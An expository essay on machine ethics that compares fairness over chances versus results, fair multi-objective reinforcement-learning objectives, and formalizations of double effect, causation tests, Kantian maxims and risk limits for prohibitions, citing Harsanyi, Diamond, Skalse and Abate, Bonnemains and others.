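Harsanyi, whose planner chooses as if facing a lottery over everyone's lives, also proved a theorem that supports adding up people's utilities. As Mongin (1994) states it, if the individuals and a moral observer all follow expected utility theory, and the observer respects the preferences the individuals share, then the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. Amartya Sen and others have denied that this is an argument for utilitarianism, but anyone who accepts the premises has to give up maximin.

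Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued against one of the premises, the sure-thing principle. Suppose the team can save only one of two people, who are alike in every way that matters. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum gives the same score to saving the first person outright and to tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives the second person a chance. But the sure-thing principle implies that if both outcomes of the toss are exactly as good as saving the first person, then so is the toss.

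A program that added up the square roots of people's chances would rank the toss above the outright rescue, as Diamond does, because it would score the toss at 1.41 and the rescue at 1. If it added up the square roots of their results instead, it would score both at 1.

Harsanyi replied that the principles of rational choice apply to social decisions as much as to individual ones. But people's own wishes also support applying fairness to chances. In the first example, both trapped people would ask for X because it gives each of them better odds, so a program that picks Y out of fairness acts against the wishes of everyone it is trying to be fair to.

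There is also a strong argument for applying fairness to results. Under strict maximin, Y never turns out worse than X, and 45% of the time it turns out better. A builder who could see the future would therefore never rank X higher, so it seems odd to rank it higher just because the outcome is unknown. (Leximin weakens this argument, because when Y fails, two people die instead of one.) The philosophers Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend a similar idea, the Principle of Full Information. If you know you would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now.

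Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, point out that Harsanyi's work makes this a hard choice. Given a few minor assumptions, only utilitarians can consistently accept both the claim that we should do whatever improves everyone's prospects and principles like Full Information. A follower of Rawls has to give up one, and both are plausible enough for careful people to disagree about which to give up.

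Fairness seems better applied to results when a decision is permanent. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, describe two people who live two units apart and need one shared facility. If a coin toss decides whose doorstep it goes on, each person's expected distance is 1, the same as with a site halfway between them, so the two plans are equal under maximin over expectations. But after the toss one person always has to travel 2, while with the halfway site both travel 1. If the facility is a clinic that will stand for decades, the loser of the toss will make the longer journey every time. Barak and Talgam-Cohen nonetheless recommend the ex ante measure for their problem, partly because their methods already assume that people care about their expected distance.

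In the dispatcher's choice between two accidents, applying maximin to chances leads to a lottery. If the team goes to Accident 1 a third of the time, the person there has a one-third chance of survival, and so does each of the three people at Accident 2 (2/3 × 0.5). No other plan gives the worst-off person better odds. The expected number of survivors is 1.33, compared with 1.5 for always going to Accident 2, so the lottery saves one fewer life on average for every six calls. Maximin over results gives no guidance, since somebody dies whatever the team does.

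### Tossing the coin again

Critics of applying fairness to chances say it makes an agent inconsistent over time. Suppose the dispatcher tosses a coin between two people and the first one wins. Before the team leaves, the program recalculates. The chances are now 1 and 0, and another toss would bring them back to 0.5 each, so it tosses again. This repeats after every toss, and the team never leaves. A program that evaluates only final results has no reason to toss again, because a second toss doesn't improve any of the possible results.

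The simplest reply is that the program should remember the first toss. Francis and Karhu give an example in which ten people could share resources equally and get 10 units each. With an unequal division, eight people would get 12 and two would get 5, so drawing lots for the larger shares gives everyone an expected 10.6. After the draw, an equal division is still possible, and without a draw it might have been best. But they find it plausible that once people have had a fair draw, we should stick to the result. A programmer can easily store the result, although the right action then depends on the past as well as on what can still happen to people.

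Another reply is to make the toss binding. People often can't bind themselves this way, but builders can sometimes lock a program so that nobody can intervene after the toss.

Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, takes a third approach and treats the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. Dying after losing a fair draw then counts as a different outcome from dying without having had a chance, so a Harsanyi-style sum can rank the coin toss higher. This answers Diamond's objection, but the builder has to assign a number to having had a chance. If a fair draw is worth 0.1 lives, the dispatcher will give up as many as 0.1 expected lives to hold one.

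### The same choice in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and learns a policy, or way of acting, that collects as much reward as possible. The total from one run is called the return. If several people's interests are at stake, the builder can record a separate return for each person, written together as R, and combine them with a function, f, such as the minimum. The builder can then train the program to maximise either of two things:

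f(E[R]): average each person's return over many runs, then combine the people

E[f(R)]: combine the people in each run, then average over the runs

Specialists call these scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. If f is the minimum, the first picks option X and the second picks option Y.

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) match the two objectives to different situations. The first suits a company that edits huge numbers of videos and cares about its average costs and delays, while the second suits a patient who will have a treatment only once and cares about how it turns out. They also discuss applying f at every step and adding up the results. In their example, three workers share tasks that expose them to poisons. A single large dose, a month's total and the average over several years can each do harm, so a responsible employer would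 need to watch all three, which the main existing methods don't do.

A rescue service takes thousands of calls, but mostly from different people, so a good average can't make up for one caller's loss. The number of calls therefore doesn't mean that the service needs the first objective by this test.

According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), many standard methods don't work with E[f(R)]. They rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. This split fails if f is the minimum, because the value of giving someone one more unit then depends on what everybody already has. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, chose E[f(R)] even though they showed that for one common fair f, the geometric mean, finding even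 a nearly optimal policy is computationally intractable.

Dütting, Feldman and Molina (*Fair Prophets*, 2026) found another difficulty with judging results. In their model, a program divides a fixed budget among n people who arrive one at a time, and it must set each share before the next person arrives. They compare its score with that of a "prophet" who sees everyone in advance. If the program is given the odds, maximin over expected benefits guarantees it at least half the prophet's score. Expected maximin over results guarantees only 1/n of that score, or a tenth for ten people, which the program can reach by giving everyone an equal share. These are worst cases, and a goal isn't wrong because it is hard to reach. Still, a builder who would ideally judge results might reasonably settle for fair chances if the program can deliver them more reliably.

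Even specialists can mix up the order. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, criticise Fan and colleagues and argue that fairness requires f(E[R]). But they then reward their program at each step for the increase in f of everyone's running totals. Over a whole run, these increases add up to f of the final totals, so the training maximises E[f(R)], the objective they had rejected. They treat the two objectives as equivalent, which is true when a policy always produces the same totals but not generally when chance is involved. If f gives the worse-off person a weight of two-thirds, X scores higher on their stated objective (0.5 against 0.45), but Y scores higher on their training reward (0.45 against 0.33).

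Heitzig and Potham deliberately mix the orders. In each situation, their agent applies a penalty for inequality to people's chances of reaching their goals. It then takes an ordinary average over the situations that might come next. They justify this averaging with standard axioms.

### What a single reward can express

Builders usually can't avoid these complications by designing a single reward that makes a standard program behave fairly. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* for rewards that consist of one number at each step and depend only on the current state and action. If such a reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several expected returns, then a weighted sum of the original rewards produces that order too. Maximin over expected returns therefore can't be reduced to a single reward, unless one person's expected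 return is never higher than anyone else's under any policy.

Diamond's example shows why. Suppose that saving the first person earns a reward of a and saving the second earns b. Tossing a coin then earns (a + b) ÷ 2 on average, which can't be higher than both a and b, so no choice of a and b can make the toss the only best policy. But maximin over chances ranks the toss highest, scoring it at 0.5 and each outright rescue at 0. Skalse and Abate describe their theorem as analogous to Harsanyi's, and it rules out the same preference for a toss that Diamond thought Harsanyi was wrong to exclude.

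They also proved that a builder can't redesign the reward to replace someone's total with, for example, its square root. If two rewards rank every conceivable history in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the total from one is just a rescaled version of the total from the other.

The running totals that Siddique and colleagues use get around part of this. Skalse and Abate keep the list of states fixed, but a builder who adds each person's total so far to the state can express E[f(R)] as a step-by-step reward. This doesn't help with f(E[R]), because the argument about the coin holds however much the state includes. A builder with standard tools can therefore aim at fair results by tracking these totals, but needs a different kind of algorithm to aim at fair chances.

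Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their results depend on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. For any single policy that always takes the same action in a given state, some reward makes that policy the best. They require the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. They also note that specialised algorithms can pursue many goals that no single reward expresses.

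### Answers from a language model

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, choose to apply fairness to final results. They model an assistant that guesses whatever a user leaves unsaid, such as which sights they would like to visit, and can ask questions first, which takes some of the user's time. Their welfare formula raises each user's utility, U, to the power 1 − γ, where a higher γ means more aversion to inequality. They explicitly average after this step, E[U^(1−γ)], rather than before it, E[U]^(1−γ).

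They prove that such an assistant never needs to answer at random, because once the user has answered the questions, some single response is at least as good as any lottery over responses. In an invented example of how this depends on the order, half the visitors to a city like museums and half like cafés. A day of only one kind is worth 9 to the visitors who like it and 1 to the others, while a mixed day is worth 4.5 to everyone because crossing town takes time. With γ at 0.5, the formula takes square roots.

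| Response | Judged by results | Judged by chances |
|---|---|---|
| Museums only | 2 | 2 |
| Coin toss between museums and cafés | 2 | 2.24 |
| Mixed day | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The assistant recommends the mixed day if it applies fairness to results, and tosses a coin if it applies fairness to chances. The mixed day seems fairer for someone who will visit only once. For someone who asks every weekend, tossing a coin each time would give a better average.

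*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) instead applies fairness to people's chances. It describes a method for a language model to write a statement on behalf of a group, and judges a lottery over possible statements by each member's expected utility. The lottery is acceptable if no subgroup could use its proportional share of the probability to make one of its members better off without making another worse off. This protects minorities before the draw, but if the group then publishes only one statement, members who dislike it must still accept it.

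### Programming what a person may not do

Builders decide what a machine will do long before it acts, often without knowing whom it will help or harm. Francis and Karhu use this fact to argue against what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which says that we may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial person would be allowed to do it in that situation. They argue that we may sometimes program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person to do.

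One of their arguments relies on deterrence rather than fairness to chances, so someone who cares only about results could accept it. Suppose the police replace their hostage negotiators with robots that immediately attack with lethal force, killing kidnappers and hostages alike. If everyone knows this, there will probably be no kidnappings. Programming the robots this way may then be permissible, even though it would be wrong for an officer to order such an attack during a real kidnapping. The argument depends on the forecast being right, because one kidnapper who hasn't heard about the robots would get the hostages killed.

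Their other argument does rely on chances. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have different blood types and the same disease. The disease will soon develop into one of three equally likely forms, each harmless to one patient and deadly to the other two. A robot can then give a drug to all three or to none. The drug cures the two who would have died and kills the one who would have lived.

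If a doctor knows which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means killing a healthy patient to save two others, which most people think is wrong. But if the builders have to program the robot before the disease develops, the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third, and giving it seems permissible. A utilitarian would give the drug in both cases, since one death is better than two, so the difference between the cases matters only to people who accept a duty not to kill.

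Someone who accepts the Principle of Full Information will object that the builders already know they would condemn the drug whichever form the disease took. Francis and Karhu reply that ordinary morality breaks this principle. Many people think preventing one death matters more than preventing any number of headaches. Delivering millions of aspirins will almost certainly cause a few deaths on the roads, yet hardly anyone wants to stop the deliveries.

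They also divide the drug into three, each affecting only one patient. Ali's drug cuts Ali's risk from two-thirds to one-third, so a doctor who doesn't know the form of the disease may give it, just as a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on someone with a deadlier cancer. The same reasoning applies to the other two drugs, and giving all three has the same effect as giving the original one. This is a good argument, but it judges each treatment by the patient's chances. A critic who looks at results can accept each step and still object to the combination, because only the combination is certain to kill someone who would have lived.

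The philosopher Johann Frick would reject the argument because he holds that each stage of a procedure must be justifiable to everyone at the time, even if a machine carries it out. Francis and Karhu answer that a machine isn't a moral agent, so only the decision to program it needs justifying. That would remove Frick's objection, but it wouldn't show that better odds for everyone are enough to justify the program. Francis and Karhu claim only that better odds count for something. They mention a case where a community fits its ambulances with brakes that won't stop for a pedestrian if stopping would kill more people on board. This could improve everyone's chances, but it still seems wrong.

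The argument from chances does not require a machine either. Francis and Karhu accept that a human who had to decide before learning the form of the disease could also give the drug. The argument depends on the builders' ignorance, which they may not be able to rely on. If the hospital staff can override the robot, they will want to stop it as soon as they learn whom the drug would kill. Francis and Karhu therefore suggest either limiting their claim to cases where nobody can intervene or arguing that a fair program gives people a reason to leave it alone.

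The dispatcher's lottery raises the same problem about timing. If the builders apply maximin to people's chances after the calls have come in, the team goes to Accident 1 a third of the time. But suppose they apply it before anyone has had an accident, when each of the four people is equally likely to be the one at Accident 1. Always going to Accident 2 then gives everyone a 37.5% chance of survival, compared with 33.3% under the lottery, so builders following maximin would choose the same program as a utilitarian. But if one of the four is a forester who always works alone, that program gives the forester no chance of survival, and maximin again requires the lottery.

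## Turning duties and prohibitions into computable rules

A builder who draws lots for the forester's sake is still maximising the worst-off person's chance of survival. People who believe in duty-based ethics don't think morality is about maximising anything, and a builder who agrees with them has no obvious need for units, discount factors or weights. But the program still has to determine which duties apply, whether an action breaks one, and what to do when two conflict.

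The machine also needs the duties themselves. Bench-Capon (2019) notes in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* that such a machine merely follows rules, so its designer has to choose them, and no designer can foresee every exception. Legislators have the same problem, so they use vague phrases such as "reasonable cause" and leave the courts to apply them to particular cases, but a program usually has to act before a court could rule.

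### Counting reasons

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) divide a machine's moral decision into three stages and write each as a function. Evaluation takes an option and its context and returns the morally relevant factors. Assessment uses those factors to determine which options are permissible. Decision then picks from the permissible options.

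In their example, a program for a social media company has to decide whether to censor the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child in the Vietnam War. Someone has posted it with an article about chemical weapons. The program marks each relevant factor as favourable (+), unfavourable (−) or neutral (0) for each option.

| Factor | Censor | Publish |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a naked child | + | − |
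| Is in the public domain | 0 | + |
| Is historically important | − | + |

Baum and Slavkovik then apply several rules to the same marks.

| Rule | Censor | Publish |
|---|---|---|
| Count the favourable factors | 1 | 2 |
| Use only the most decisive factor | − | − |
| Permit an option with at least two favourable factors | Not permitted | Permitted |
| Let any unfavourable factor veto an option | Not permitted | Not permitted |

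The second row is a tie because historical importance counts decisively against censoring, while the child's nudity counts decisively against publishing. If historical importance decided both options, the program would publish, and if nudity decided both, it would censor.

The count depends on how the builder divides up the factors. Baum and Slavkovik list the fact that the child in the photograph, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is still alive, but they don't include it among the three facts they score. If a builder scored it as a reason to censor, there would be two factors on each side, and the two-factor rule would permit both options. If the builder instead merged public domain status and historical importance into one factor, the public's interest in seeing the picture, there would be one factor on each side, and the rule would permit neither.

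All these builders could agree that a platform should protect children and preserve the historical record. The veto is the hardest rule to defend, because the program has to do something even when it permits nothing. It could ask a person, but the picture stays online or offline in the meantime. (Baum and Slavkovik argue that putting such questions to a vote only moves the moral choices elsewhere.)

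The dispatcher has a similar problem if its builders believe in a duty to rescue people instead of a duty to maximise welfare. If the relevant factors are that someone will certainly survive and that more people might survive, each accident has one factor in its favour. If the program instead counts a separate duty to try to rescue each person, Accident 2 has three duties in its favour and Accident 1 has one, whatever the odds of success.

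### Weighing a harm against a benefit

The doctrine of double effect has its roots in Catholic theology. In its usual form, it permits an action with both good and bad effects only if the action is not wrong in itself, the agent doesn't intend the bad effects, the bad effects are not a means to the good ones, and the good effects are in proportion to the bad. The standard illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five people. According to the doctrine, a bystander may divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, because that death is a side effect. But the bystander may not push a heavy man off a bridge to stop the trolley, because that would use him as a means.

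Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, wrote a version for machines. They describe a situation as a list of facts, each with two opposite values, such as "five people alive" and "five people dead". A decision leads to an event, and the event changes some of the facts. The designer labels the resulting facts positive or negative, and labels each decision good, neutral or bad in itself. A decision is acceptable if it passes three tests:

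1. The decision is good or neutral in itself.
2. No negative fact is a way of bringing about a positive one. A fact is a way of bringing about another if the second follows it in every possible future.
3. The negative facts are proportionate to the positive ones, which means that their importance is lower or about the same.

They leave out the test of intention, on the assumption that nobody would design a machine to want harm.

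Bonnemains and colleagues' main example is a military drone on its way to destroy an automated missile launcher programmed to attack an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians. They applied three ethical frameworks to this choice, and tried the utilitarian one both with and without a rule that people matter more than goods.

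| Framework | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Utilitarian, no ranking | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Duty-based | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on the test of proportion |

The duty-based framework permits both decisions because the researchers labelled both as good in themselves. Double effect forbids blocking the missile because they listed the drone's destruction as a negative fact and treated it as the means of saving the civilians. The researchers notice that this rules out self-sacrifice, and ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. Many followers of the doctrine would say that losing a drone is an expense, not the kind of harm the doctrine restricts. A builder who counted only harm to people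 would find nothing wrong with blocking the missile.

The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on how the program compares a set of harms with a set of benefits. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two criteria:

- **Each for one:** every harm must be proportionate to at least one benefit.
- **One for each:** for every benefit, there must be at least one harm that is proportionate to it.

Destroying the launcher causes one harm, to the civilians, and has three benefits: the drone survives, the mission succeeds and the factory is safe. The researchers assume that the harm is proportionate to the factory's safety but not to the drone's survival. The decision therefore passes "each for one" and fails "one for each". If the designer had listed only the factory's safety as a benefit, the decision would pass both. It seems wrong that an extra benefit can make an action unacceptable. As written,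 "one for each" even rejects an action that has benefits and no harms, because there is no harm to match with the benefits.

"Each for one" has a different weakness, since a single benefit can justify any number of harms. Suppose the dispatcher sends the team to Accident 1, saving one person and leaving three others to die. Each death is as important as the life saved, so each is proportionate and the decision passes. A program that added up the harms would compare three deaths with one life and probably reject the decision.

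*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) requires the total benefit minus the total harm, up to a chosen time horizon, to be greater than a chosen minimum. If the minimum is three lives, an action that saves five people and kills one passes, with a net gain of four. So does an action that saves 104 people and kills 100. The doctrine's usual statement does not specify whether to compare benefit and harm by difference or by ratio. A builder who uses a ratio would treat these two actions very differently, because the first saves five people for each one it kills and the second saves barely more than one.

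Bonnemains and colleagues identify many places where a designer's judgement enters their system. Somebody selects and calibrates the sensors, decides which facts to record, and labels them positive or negative. Whether a decision is bad in itself can depend on the context, since reporting a criminal to the authorities is different from reporting someone in 1945. The system ranks people above goods regardless of amounts, so a sprained ankle would outweigh the loss of a factory. They think writing ethics formally makes these subjective choices easier to find but doesn't remove them.

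### When a harm counts as a means

Programmers have defined "means" in ways that give different verdicts, although the word seems less vague than "proportion". One common method, the but-for test, treats one fact as a cause of another if both are true and the second would not have been true without the first.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) used this test in a program for a smart home. A fire breaks out at night. The house can turn on the lights and tell people to leave, and they can find their way out only if the lights are on. The programmers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The total is 9, so the good effect easily outweighs the bad one. But the lights are a but-for cause of people's safety, which makes a bad effect a means to a good one, so the program ruled out the evacuation.

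The team that built the system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher are inclined to list the use of electricity as a separate effect of turning on the lights, so that the lights themselves have no negative value. People would still escape if the lights somehow used no electricity, so the electricity is only a side effect. They tell the story partly to show that it isn't enough for users to approve a machine's values in advance, because most people who read the list of facts and values would have missed the problem.

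The solution is sensible for lights but dangerous as a general method, because a programmer could use it to permit pushing the man off the bridge. The man's body stops the trolley, so the five people would be safe even if he survived, and his death therefore counts as a side effect under the but-for test. Defenders of the doctrine often reply that being hit by a trolley is too close to being killed for anyone to intend one without the other. A builder who accepts this reply still has to specify how closely two events must be connected for the program to treat intending one as intending the other.

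Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a different test for whether a bad effect is a means to a good one. Their program deletes all its information about the people and objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer happens, the program counts the bad effect as a means. This gives the right answer when a stone breaks a window, because the window stays whole if we remove the stone. But suppose a hospital robot assigns a nurse to a patient with flu, and the nurse catches it while the patient recovers. If the program deletes the nurse, the patient doesn't recover, so it counts the nurse's infection as a means. The but-for test gives a better answer here, because the patient would have recovered even if the nurse had stayed healthy.

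Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and offer it as a first attempt. They also discuss a looser principle, the doctrine of triple effect, which allows an agent to use a harm as a means as long as the agent does not intend the harm. A builder who prefers this version needs a separate record of what the machine intends. Dennis and Fisher's program has such a record, but it is a list the programmers wrote.

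### Two causes that would each be enough

The but-for test has a well-known weakness when two causes would each produce the result alone. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) describe a village that takes its drinking water from a polluted river. Upstream, one factory makes loudspeakers and another makes medicines that some patients need to survive. Waste from either factory is enough to overwhelm the village's treatment plant. Both start production at the same time, and the village loses its water.

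According to the but-for test, neither factory caused the loss, because it would have happened without either one. Sarmiento and colleagues prefer the NESS test, from the legal scholar Richard Wright. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The loudspeaker factory's waste is a necessary part of one such set, and the medicine factory's waste is a necessary part of another, so both are causes. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, only that factory is a cause under the NESS test, because its waste has already done the damage.

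| Situation | But-for test | NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| Both factories start together | Neither | Both |
| Loudspeaker factory starts first | Neither | Loudspeaker factory |

Suppose a separate program controls each factory, and both programs have a duty not to cause the loss of drinking water. If they use the but-for test and each predicts that the other factory will run, both will start production. The village will lose its water without either program breaking its rule. With the NESS test, both programs would classify starting production as a violation.

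This is a strong argument against the but-for test, but not a conclusive one. If the loudspeaker factory will run whatever happens, shutting the medicine factory would deprive patients of their drugs without giving the village any water. A builder who wants the duty to guide a machine's choices may therefore prefer a test of whether holding back would help, while someone who thinks that a duty forbids taking part in a harm will prefer the NESS test. Sarmiento and colleagues point out that few machine ethics systems model causation, and that many of these use the but-for test. Some of their designers acknowledge the test's limits. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives the example of an agent who shoots someone already dying of poison. By the but-for test, the shot did not cause the death.

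### Kant's universal law test

The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought we could derive our duties from a single principle, the categorical imperative. In one version, a person considers a maxim, the principle behind an action, and imagines a world where everyone acts on it. If the person can't consistently want to act on the maxim in that world, the action is wrong. For example, a borrower's maxim might be to get money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the borrower would get nothing.

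This looks like a good basis for a program, because nobody has to write a list of duties. In 2006 the philosopher Thomas Powers suggested three kinds of logic that could express it, though Lindner and Bentzen point out that he did not work out the details. Two later programs work them out. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added about 100 lines of code to an existing logic in Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking proofs. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, developed a new logic for the purpose.

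Both had to choose what counts as a contradiction. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the action would be impossible in the imagined world. False promises, for example, would be impossible if promising had died out. But people could still kill each other in a world full of murderers, so it is hard to forbid murder on this reading. Singh and Olson use the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose. Killing a rival to get a secure job would not work if other candidates did the same, because one of them might kill you. Another reading appeals to the natural purposes of human beings. Kant's followers still disagree about which reading is best.

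The wording of the maxim often matters more. Singh's program represents a maxim as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. A man called John Doe could therefore adopt the maxim of lying for easy money only if his name is John Doe. This maxim passes the test, because people would still trust each other if only the John Does lied. Singh accepts that this is a limitation and that somebody has to decide which circumstances are morally relevant.

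A maxim that fails can pass once it is narrow enough, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 40% of borrowers are short of money, and that lenders keep lending as long as no more than 5% of promises are false. The maxim "When I am short of money, I will make a false promise to get a loan" fails, because 40% of promises would be false. If the maxim applies only to people who are short of money and left-handed, about 4% would be false, and it passes. A builder could lower the limit to 3%, but a dishonest borrower could then get under it by also limiting the maxim to people born in a particular month.

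Olson prevents this by leaving circumstances out of the maxim and replacing names with general terms such as "every agent". But circumstances can also justify an exception. The maxim "I will run red lights to arrive sooner" fails because the junctions would jam if everyone acted on it, but an ambulance driver needs an exception. Under Olson's method, the driver can include the relevant detail in the purpose and run red lights "to get a dying patient to hospital". However, the maxim of a driver who runs red lights to reach a small choir's Tuesday rehearsal would also pass, since too few people share that purpose to jam the junctions.

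Olson's proof that false promises are wrong also relies on the very strong assumption that people believe promises only if nobody ever breaks one. A single broken promise would then destroy all trust, so the borrower's plan would fail even if nobody copied it, and imagining a universal law adds nothing to the proof. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to extend the logic to express "few" and "most". Somebody will then have to decide what proportion counts as "most", just as the builder had to choose between 5% and 3%.

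The description of the act can change the verdict too. Olson gives the example of a murderer who describes the killing as destroying a collection of cells. The description is true, and a maxim worded that way might pass. Kantians would call the description dishonest, but seeing why takes moral judgement, which the program was meant to reduce the need for.

In other cases, Kantians disagree about which description is right. A murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend is at home. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing what people told them, so lying to protect a friend seems to fail the test. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied that the murderer hides his intentions and assumes you don't know them, so the maxim is really about lying to a liar, who would still believe you. Singh's program also classifies such a lie as permissible, but without using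 the main part of Korsgaard's argument. According to a note in the code, the proof doesn't use the assumptions about belief because they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

### Treating people as ends

Lindner and Bentzen chose another version of the categorical imperative, which forbids treating a person as a means without also treating them as an end. In their program, an action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them. They offer two readings of treating someone as a means. The narrow reading covers affecting the person through something that helps to cause the goal, while the broad one includes affecting them through any direct consequence of the action.

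The two readings lead to different verdicts on the bystander who diverts the trolley from five people to one. The death of the one person does nothing to save the five, so on the narrow reading the bystander doesn't treat that person as a means and may pull the lever. On the broad reading, the bystander treats the person as a means, and pulling the lever is wrong because none of the bystander's goals benefits that person. Lindner and Bentzen think the narrow reading is closer to ordinary language and the broad one to what some people expect of a Kantian. They leave the choice to whoever uses the program.

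The result also depends on what the programmer lists as a goal. For example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. If Celia's happiness is the only goal on the list, the program forbids the gift, even though it pleases everyone. If the programmer adds Alice's happiness to the list, the program permits the gift, although a robot delivering the flowers would do the same thing in both cases.

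Under both readings, Bob may ignore Alice when she is drowning, because he doesn't use her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a principle that the agent should choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. If the dispatcher followed this principle, it would send the team to Accident 2, where the goal is to save three people. It would do so even if the chance of success there were only 10%, because the principle does not depend on the probability of success.

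### Prohibitions under risk

Someone who believes that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person also needs to know what to do about actions that only might kill one. A program can't forbid every action with some chance of killing someone, because that would rule out driving. But if it forbids only actions that are certain to kill, it permits almost anything. The obvious solution is to set a limit on the risk, such as a 1% chance of breaking the prohibition.

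*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raises a problem for this solution. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. If the skier is doing it on purpose, shooting may be justified, but if not, the shooter kills an innocent person. Suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, and the rule allows shooting only if that chance is at most 5%. Shooting either skier is within the limit, but shooting both exceeds it, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%.

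A rule can consistently permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. A library, for example, may let people borrow either of two books but not both. But if there is a duty to save the people below each slope, the rule requires each shot and forbids firing both. A program that planned both shots at once would refuse, while one that evaluated them separately would fire twice.

Machines that act all day have the same problem on a larger scale. If the limit is a 1% chance of a violation per act, a program is allowed to perform 100 independent acts that each carry a 0.9% chance. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. Few people who accept an absolute prohibition would knowingly approve a plan with that much risk.

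*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends limits of this kind by arguing that if we owe the duty not to kill to each person separately, we have no reason to add up the risks to different people. When 100 acts each expose a different person to a 0.9% risk, each act can be justified to the person it endangers. But if all 100 acts expose the same person, that person faces about a 60% risk and has good reason to complain. A program that follows this reply therefore has to record the risks it has already imposed on each person. Critics can still object that the builders expect the program to kill somebody.

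Another option is to limit the total risk. To keep the chance of any violation in 100 acts below 1%, each act can carry a risk of only about 0.01%. But the builder has to decide what period the limit covers. If it covers the machine's whole working life, the program may use up its allowance and have to stop, perhaps while someone needs its help. If the allowance renews every morning, the total risk over a year could be very high.

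The builder could also abandon limits and give each violation a large negative value. If a violation counts as the loss of 1,000 lives, a 0.9% risk of one counts as the loss of nine, and the program will take that risk only to save more than nine. These values add up the same way whether the program evaluates its acts together or separately, so the inconsistency disappears. But the program would then deliberately kill an innocent person to save 1,001 others, which an absolute prohibition forbids. Making the value infinite prevents this, but then the slightest difference in the chance of a violation outweighs any number of lives.

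Builders who prefer a limit per act still have to define an act. A program could get around a 1% limit by splitting an action with a 1.8% risk into two steps with a risk of about 0.9% each. Programs that control vehicles split their actions anyway, because they replan many times a second. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, and the limit for each is a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. An hour's drive involves 36,000 decisions, so if the risks are independent and each is at the limit, the car has about a 3.5% chance of killing someone in that hour.

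## Shortcuts when the full calculation is too large

A car that makes ten decisions a second, with ten options each time, has ten billion possible sequences of actions for the next second. A computer that scored a million of these sequences a second would need almost three hours to plan one second of driving. If each action could turn out in two ways, there would be about ten trillion possible sequences of actions and outcomes, and a single cyclist with ten options at each step would multiply that total by another ten billion. A builder who wants the car to maximize welfare therefore has to leave out most of the calculation.

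When many sequences of events lead to the same situation, a program can save work without losing accuracy by valuing that situation once and reusing the result. But there can still be too many situations to value, because thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to describe more than a billion of them, and a busy street involves far more than thirty such facts.

### What the complexity results prove

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how the computation needed to follow a moral theory grows with the size of the problem. One of the simplest results assumes that a consequentialist program has an "oracle" that instantly supplies the correct value of any plan, which is impossible in practice. The program may use each available action at most once. With four actions there are 15 combinations, or 64 plans if the order matters. With 20 actions there are about a million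 combinations and 6.6 billion billion ordered plans, so a program that consulted the oracle a billion times a second would need more than 200 years to check them all. It can't skip any of them, because the value of a plan may differ from the sum of its parts, as when two ambulances go to the same casualty and save only one person.

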